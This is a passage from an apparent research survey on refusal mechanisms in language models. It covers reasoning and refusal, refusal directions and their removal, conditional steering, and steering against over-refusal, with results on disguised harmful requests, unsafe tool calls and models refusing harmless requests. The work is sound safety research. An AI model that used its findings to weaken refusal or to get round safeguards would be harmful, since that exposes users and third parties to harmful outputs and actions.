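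To test apparent deliberation more directly, they looked for places where the reasoning swings from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or back, and sampled 100 answers from before and after each swing. Only 15% to 34% of reasoning chains contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the same direction as the text. So the model can appear to be weighing the request when the outcome is already settled, though some of the weighing does affect the outcome.

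Turning reasoning on changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. It didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-OSS refused more harmful and more harmless requests, while the other three models tended to refuse fewer of each.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models on tasks unrelated to refusal. Activations from before the reasoning began predicted the models' answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly. Prediction was much worse on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped the models most. Refusal may follow the same pattern, with the model's decision easier to predict before reasoning when a request is obviously harmful than when it is borderline.

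### Refusal that fades before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the predicted refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. In models that refuse more reliably, the score dropped little or not at all.

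They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that lower the refusal score at those tokens. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful replies below 10%; in two of the models, it had been roughly 20% to 40%. Restoring refusal through an intervention is stronger evidence than the probe score. It also suggests that these models had the information they needed to refuse but didn't use it in the answer.

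It is less certain that the high score represents an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary requests that were answered, so it may detect harmful content rather than refusal. A model that discusses a burglary throughout its reasoning would then score high whether or not it was going to refuse. Under this interpretation, the models recognised the harm but never decided to refuse.

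Other findings also suggest that reasoning can work against refusal. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the models refused more often. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less safe only when their reasoning is on, and proposes training them to make the safety decision before they start reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that models can lower their estimate of how harmful a request is as they reason. This explanation differs from one in which a signal stays high until the last few tokens, although each could apply to different models.

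A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it will refuse. In one example from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then complied. Across several safety tests, Chan, Yong and Bach used either the text of the reasoning or its activations to predict whether the final answer would be safe. On one test, a linear probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 69, compared with 52 for the best text-based method. The advantage is less clear in two DeepSeek models, where the probe had a higher F1 score but did not do better on a measure that covers all possible thresholds.

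### A direction from the prompt and one from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each of their four models, both by difference in means:

- **The prompt contrast** compares requests that the model refused in at least 80% of its answers with requests that it answered at least as consistently. The activations are averages over the prompt-end tokens.
- **The reasoning contrast** compares chains of thought after which the model refused all five times with chains after which it complied all five times. The activations are averages over every token of the reasoning.

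Both sides of each contrast come from the same pool of harmful and borderline requests, which reduces the topic confound, but the refused requests are probably still more severe. The reasoning contrast also has a problem of its own. A chain that leads to refusal is likely to mention laws, policies and harm, so the average over the chain reflects that subject matter as well as any decision to refuse.

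Neither direction clearly controls refusal better. On 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, removing the reasoning direction reduced refusal more in the DeepSeek Llama model, while removing the prompt direction reduced it more in the other three. On a broader set of 487 requests, removing the reasoning direction reduced refusal more in all four models, though in two of them the difference was about one percentage point or less. Unfinished outputs counted as refusals, which made the prompt direction look weaker in GPT-OSS because removing it often stopped the model from finishing its reasoning.

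The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. But the contrasts use different tokens, and dissimilar vectors can still share a mechanism. The removal tests also covered the reasoning and the answer together, so they can't show at which stage either direction matters. The study didn't test whether adding either vector on harmless requests is sufficient to induce refusal.

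### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

To separate the effect of the activations from that of the text, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the DeepSeek Llama model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They took one vector from the last prompt-end token and another from the end of the reasoning. They tested both with the original reasoning kept fixed, and used the prompt-end vector for the remaining conditions:

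| Reasoning | Vector during the answer | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | On | Activations against the original text |
| Removed | On | Activations without any reasoning |
| Rewritten under steering | On | Activations and text together |
| Rewritten under steering | Off | The rewritten text alone |

The two vectors had similar effects, so where a vector was extracted mattered much less than what was done with the reasoning. When the original reasoning was kept, the model still refused in most cases despite the steering. It refused less when the reasoning was missing, and rarely when it had rewritten the reasoning under steering. The rewritten reasoning alone had about half the effect of the rewritten reasoning and steering combined. Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and written reasoning together maintain refusal, and that the written reasoning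 can preserve it when the activations change.

The same design could measure how a vector induces refusal. Suppose a reasoning model never refuses a request for a soup recipe. It refuses in 30% of runs when a refusal vector is added but its original reasoning is kept, in 40% when it reasons with the vector on and answers with it off, and in 80% when the vector is on for both. The direct effect of the activations is 30 percentage points, the effect through the text is 40, and the remaining 10 appear only when the two are combined. In the actual experiment, the two separate effects added up to nearly all of the combined effect.

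The results come from a single model. Yang and colleagues report the most effective layer for each condition, which may exaggerate the effects, and they don't report how often the model refuses with the reasoning removed and no vector added. Refusal is also difficult to measure in reasoning models. On 50 hand-labelled answers, a list of set phrases found only 36% of the refusals, so Yang and colleagues used a safety classifier, which found 84%.

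Ri and colleagues provide evidence from more models that text can induce refusal without any edits to activations. They tested a method that places a short reminder about safety at the start of the reasoning. With the reminder, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 31% of harmful requests, down from 71%, but refused 49% of harmless ones, up from 21%. In GPT-OSS-20B, both rates changed by only about 4 percentage points.

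### Generated text as part of the model's state

These experiments complicate the question of where refusal is located. After each step, the model's own output becomes part of its input. In simplified form,

$$h_t=F(w_1,\dots,w_t)+\delta,\qquad w_{t+1}\sim p(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_t$ are the tokens so far, $F$ is the model's normal computation, $\delta$ is the researcher's edit and $h_t$ is the resulting activation, from which the model predicts the next token. Setting $\delta$ back to zero doesn't undo the edit's effect, because the words chosen under it remain in the text. The reverse also holds. If the text already says that the request is harmful and that the model should decline, $F$ can recompute a refusal signal at every new token, even after an edit has weakened it at earlier ones.

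A claim about where refusal arises in the model has to specify whether the reasoning text was kept fixed or rewritten after the activation edit. If the researcher keeps the reasoning fixed, the edit may look weak because the original text still steers the model toward its original answer. If the model rewrites the reasoning, the edit may look strong even though most of its effect came through words written hundreds of tokens later. Direct replies have the same feedback, since a model that has written "I cannot" is likely to continue refusing, but they have much less text before the answer begins.

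Cross-model patching would face this problem too. In the loop that Chen and colleagues used, the source model reads text that the receiving model wrote, and a chain of thought adds much more of it. A useful control would be to give the receiving model the source model's reasoning as text, without patching. Text can also pass between models that can't exchange vectors because their residual streams have different widths, as when Yamaguchi and colleagues moved opening sentences from the DeepSeek Llama model to the DeepSeek Qwen model.

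It is unclear how well these findings apply to larger reasoning models. The DeepSeek Llama model appears in the studies by Yamaguchi, Yang, Yin and Chan and colleagues, and its developers document no safety-specific training after distillation. The model may have learned to imitate the wording of careful reasoning without learning to base its decision on that reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers did train it to reason about safety rules, was less sensitive to both the opening sentence and the added reminder, but it is only one model and it refuses most harmful requests anyway.

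## How precisely steering changes refusal

Steering can also be used to repair a chat model, for example by making it refuse harmful requests that it currently answers. This is a stricter test than the experiments so far, because the model must remain useful. A vector that makes it refuse everything is good evidence about refusal but fails as a repair. A precise edit changes the replies to the requests it targets and little else, so the model should still answer harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones.

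### Steering only when a request seems harmful

The simplest way to limit side effects is to leave most requests alone. Lee and colleagues proposed this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025). Their method uses a refusal vector $r$ and a condition vector $c$, which the researcher computes by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, reimplemented the method and write its rule as

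$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)>\theta\big]\,r$$

The method measures how similar the activation $h$ is to its own projection onto $c$. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 and the method adds the refusal vector at strength $\alpha$. Otherwise the term is 0 and the model runs without steering. The formula is a slight simplification, since the method checks the similarity in one layer and adds the vector in several later ones.

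Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, use two models. Their receiving models are versions of Llama-2 7B that they fine-tuned on finance, medicine or mathematics. These models had no safety training and answered many harmful requests. The source model is Meta's Llama-2 chat model, which comes from the same base model and refuses reliably. In each model, Wang and colleagues compute a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at the last prompt token, then rescale it to length 1. The receiving model's own vector $s$ determines whether to steer, and the chat model's vector $v$ supplies the change:

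$$g=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\cdot s+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x'=x+\alpha\,g\,v$$

Here $a$ is the receiving model's activation at the last prompt token, and $x$ is its activation at any token in the steered layers. The offset $b$ is minus the average of $a\cdot s$ over the example prompts, so the gate $g$ opens when a request's $a\cdot s$ is above that average.

In the earlier two-number example, the harmful requests gave (3,1) and (5,3), the harmless ones gave (1,1) and (1,3), and the difference in means points along (1,0). The components along it are 3, 5, 1 and 1, which average 2.5, so $b=-2.5$. Suppose a new request for help with a burglary gives (4,2). Then $a\cdot s+b=4-2.5=1.5$, and the gate opens. With $\alpha=4$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the activation becomes (6.4,5.2). If a request for a soup recipe gives (1,2), the result is −1.5, so the gate stays closed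 and the model answers without steering. But a harmless question about how burglars choose houses might give (3,2). The result is then 0.5, so the question gets the same push towards refusal as the burglary request.

Without InferAligner, the three fine-tuned models gave harmful replies to 32–38% of harmful requests; with it, they gave none. On 500 requests worded to get around refusal, InferAligner reduced the share of harmful replies from 21–48% to at most 0.2%. Accuracy on finance, medicine and mathematics tests was the same to one decimal place.

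The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of precision than it seems. Exam questions and maths problems look nothing like harmful requests, so the gate probably stayed closed and the models ran unsteered. Wang and colleagues describe these tasks as clearly harmless, and they didn't test questions like the one about how burglars choose houses. The harmful test requests also came from the same collection as the prompts used to build the vectors, which made them easier for the gate to detect.

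Wang and colleagues also tried steering with the receiving model's own vector. Adding it barely reduced harmful replies, although the same vector worked well in the gate. This fits the idea that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, since these models could apparently recognise harm along a direction that didn't lead to refusal. Subtracting the vector did reduce harmful replies, but the replies that replaced them were vague or off topic, and a judge that checks only for harm counts such replies as successes.

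When no suitable chat model exists, Wang and colleagues suggest returning a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens, and report a similar effect. The low rate of harmful replies may therefore depend mostly on the gate, which is just a linear classifier. The added vector matters more for the content of the refusals, because the steered models explain what is wrong with a request.

### A vector from another model family

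InferAligner requires two models with residual streams of the same width, and Wang and colleagues always used models from one family. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) removes this restriction with a method called CREST. CREST runs both models on the same 100 prompts and finds the matrix $W$ that best converts the source model's activations into the receiving model's. A direction $d$ from the source model then becomes $Wd$ in the receiving model. But each activation contains thousands of numbers, so many different matrices would fit 100 prompts perfectly, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that $Wd$ has the same meaning as $d$.

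CREST's gate uses the start of the reply instead of the request. The receiving model first writes up to 15 tokens unsteered. CREST then computes the cosine similarity between the resulting activation and a direction that points from unsafe replies to safe ones, and converts it into a threat score:

$$\text{threat}=\frac{1-\cos}{2}$$

A similarity of −0.2 gives a score of 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, CREST steers the next 50 tokens at about 73% of its maximum strength and then stops. A similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the model continues unsteered.

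Gan and colleagues used a Llama chat model as the source and tested specialised models from three other families. A Qwen coding model wrote insecure code in 14% of cases, down from 18%. A Mistral mathematics model gave safe responses on XSTest 96% of the time, up from 92%. A medical model based on Gemma refused 99% of unsafe requests before and after. Performance in each specialism changed by at most one percentage point.

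These gains are modest, since the improvement of up to 22.2% that Gan and colleagues report is a relative reduction in insecure code, equal to 4 percentage points. Writing safer code is also different from refusing. The medical result shows little about side effects, because the maximum strength there was a sixtieth of the strength in the other two models. The results also depend on the gate's threshold. When Gan and colleagues replaced the calibrated threshold with fixed ones, a low threshold severely damaged the model's abilities and a high one reduced safety. They didn't test wording designed to get around refusal.

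### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

PatchBench tests the case that the InferAligner experiments leave out. For each chat model, Canesse and colleagues collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They had a language model write 29 variations of each request. Nineteen are still harmful but use different wording, spelling, punctuation or language. The other ten are harmless; five keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its harmful words. A precise repair would make the model refuse the original and its harmful variations but still answer the harmless ones.

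Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four models. They call the methods activation patching, but all four add vectors to activations, which is steering. Unconditional steering adds a refusal vector on every request, and conditional steering adds the same vector only when a set condition is met. AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds the result to the activation. They fitted the matrix so that this result is close to zero on harmless example prompts and close to the refusal vector on harmful ones. AdaSteer combines two vectors and sets the strength of each according to where the activation lies.

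The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless variations refused. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in percentage points across the four models:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 1.4 | 32.2 / 0.8 | 31.2 / 2.9 | 18.2 / 1.2 | – |
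| Unconditional | 95.6 / 33.2 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 | −6.2 to −21.6 |
| Conditional | 82.5 / 17.6 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 58.5 / 23.2 | −0.1 to −3.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 5.8 | 73.2 / 4.2 | 87.7 / 26.2 | 65.8 / 5.2 | −2.5 to −10.3 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 15.6 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 88.5 / 34.7 | 87.6 / 13.3 | −2.5 to −11.9 |

Every method greatly increased refusal of harmful requests but also increased refusal of harmless variations. Unconditional steering was the least precise and made Gemma refuse nearly three quarters of the harmless variations. AlphaSteer came close to repairing refusal precisely in Qwen, but it made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless variations.

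Canesse and colleagues emphasise that a general test can miss this damage. Conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised its refusal of harmless variations by 26.3 points. AlphaSteer in Llama and AdaSteer in Qwen showed a smaller contrast, each lowering the score by 2.5 points while raising refusal of harmless variations by 23.3 and 14.2 points, respectively. The damage from unconditional steering was easier to detect because it lowered MMLU scores by more than 20 points in Qwen and Mistral.

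Conditional and unconditional steering use the same vector and strength, so comparing their results also gives a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. In Llama, unconditional steering raised refusal of harmless variations by 49.3 points, and conditional steering raised it by 26.3. If the gate's opening did not depend on how the model would respond to the vector, it opened on about half of these requests. It must have opened on very few exam questions, because unconditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 6.2 points.

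Computing the condition vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones that use similar words might produce a better gate. Canesse and colleagues computed it from harmful requests and everyday instructions, which are easy to tell apart, and used harmless variations only to tune the settings. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer used more varied harmless examples, which may explain part of their advantage.

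The ranking of methods doesn't hold for every model either. In Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AlphaSteer produced the most refusals of both harmful requests (79.7%) and harmless variations (25.2%). With unconditional steering, the model refused 62.5% of harmful requests and 5.5% of harmless variations. The judge model agreed with human labels on 92.6% of 202 replies and missed refusals more often than it reported false ones, so the true over-refusal rates may be slightly higher than those reported.

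### Steering against over-refusal

A researcher can also steer in the opposite direction, to make a model answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. A precise edit would leave refusal of harmful requests unchanged. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five such methods on four chat models, using versions designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They measured safety on plain harmful requests and on the same kind of request with wording meant to get around refusal. The table gives the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points:

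| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 to +10 | −10 to +1 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4 to +10 | −3 to +5 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +1 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 to +18 | +4 | −16 to −10 |

On the standard tests, the edits looked fairly precise. The models answered more harmless requests, and most methods changed safety on plain harmful requests only slightly, although some lowered the Llama models' safety scores by 7 to 10 points. Scores on MMLU and a set of maths problems did not drop much, except that one trained vector cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%.

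Safety on disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. It fell most for Llama-3.1-8B, where only 55% of replies to such requests had been safe before steering. The methods that reduced over-refusal the most also tended to reduce safety the most.

Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on their plot of activations at the last prompt token, in which disguised harmful requests were much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would also affect the disguised ones. The plot shows only two dimensions, and the researchers didn't test the explanation with an intervention, but the explanation is consistent with Chua and colleagues' finding that some disguised requests produce only a weak signal of harm.

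One of the five methods keeps the over-refusal direction at right angles to the direction for justified refusals. It reduced safety less than most of the others did, but still by 9 to 25 points, perhaps because later layers mix the two directions again.

### Refusal in tool calls

A model with tools can cause harm by acting, for example by transferring money, even if it would refuse the same request in text. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested how well refusal carries over from text to tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, with each request in three versions: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as a request for protected patient data or a trade without the required approval. The models wrote the calls, but no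 software executed them.

Five chat models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When the same models had tools and no added pressure, between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it rarely used tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts with tools also name specific tools, so the difference in wording could explain part of the gap.

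To find out whether a weaker refusal signal caused the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction $\hat r$ of length 1 from the chat prompts. At the last prompt token, the activation's component along $\hat r$ was lower with tools in four of the five models. It also helped predict what the model would do. Given a random unsafe case and a random other case, the unsafe one had the lower component between 76% and 86% of the time. The researchers then restored the component to its value $p_{\text{chat}}$ on the matched prompt without tools:

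$$h' = h+\big(p_{\text{chat}}-\hat r\cdot h\big)\,\hat r$$

If the component is 5 in chat and 2 with tools, the edit adds $3\hat r$ and leaves everything at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged. The table shows how many unsafe calls this reversed in each model. The last two columns divide the reversals into cases where the model made a safe call and cases where it made none:

| Model | Prompts with unsafe calls | Unsafe calls reversed | Safe call instead | No call |
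|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 12% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In four of the five models, restoring the component reversed only a minority of unsafe calls. Most reversals happened because the model didn't call a tool, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction influences whether a model acts but has little effect on how safely it acts. Llama's starting rate of 61% is about twice its rate in the main behavioural test, so its results may be less comparable with the others.

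The shares may be low partly because the direction was poorly chosen. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the difference in means was longest, which favours late layers because the residual stream grows with depth. All five chosen layers are in the last fifth of the model, a range that Arditi and colleagues exclude. When Gupta and colleagues added the direction on harmless chat prompts, Qwen refused 33% of them and Llama 24%, but Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. A better direction might therefore reverse more unsafe calls.

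Gemma's 90% needs a different explanation, since its direction barely induced refusal in chat. The edit may have disrupted tool use. Steering with a random direction of the same size would be a good test, but Gupta and colleagues used their random-direction control only on chat prompts.

A safety reminder in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's request, also reduced unsafe calls. Among requests the models refused in chat, the share that led to unsafe calls fell from 37% with neutral instructions to 11% with the reminder in Llama, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Editing activations should work better than such a reminder to justify the extra work.

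### Checks for an edit

Before researchers describe an edit as a precise change to refusal, it should pass five checks:

- A random direction of equal size should have a much smaller effect. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, who study over-refusal of emotionally worded requests, ran this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a refusal direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 17.2% to 24.0%, while a random direction lowered it to 15.6%. In Qwen3-8B, both directions raised it from 6.3% to 8.9%, so the increase in Qwen is no evidence that the refusal direction matters. A direction built from refusal-related SAE features did better and raised it to 11.7%.

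- The effect should hold over a range of strengths, with the side effects measured at each one. In the agent study, moderate steering cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without reducing its use of tools on harmless ones. The strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed almost nine in ten harmless calls. Researchers have to repeat this test for each model, because post-training can change how strongly a model responds to steering.

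- Incoherent output should count separately, neither as a refusal nor as a safe reply. In Gemma, one of the edits by Gupta and colleagues reduced unsafe tool calls from 13% to zero, but only because the model no longer wrote coherent text. They screened the output for such failures and didn't interpret refusal rates from any condition where at least a quarter of it was incoherent.

- The model should still answer harmless requests that share either the words or the structure of harmful ones. These are separate tests. When Canesse and colleagues used AlphaSteer on Llama, it rarely refused harmless requests because of their words but often refused those with a similar structure. A test set that only reused harmful words would have made the edit look precise.

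- General ability should stay close to its original level, preferably on more than one kind of task. A variant of the method that Miao and colleagues propose almost eliminated over-refusal in Llama but lowered its MMLU score from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what random guessing would achieve on questions with four options. The choice of task also matters. For the full method in Qwen, their main comparison reports summarisation, which was slightly better than before, while a separate test shows that MMLU fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.
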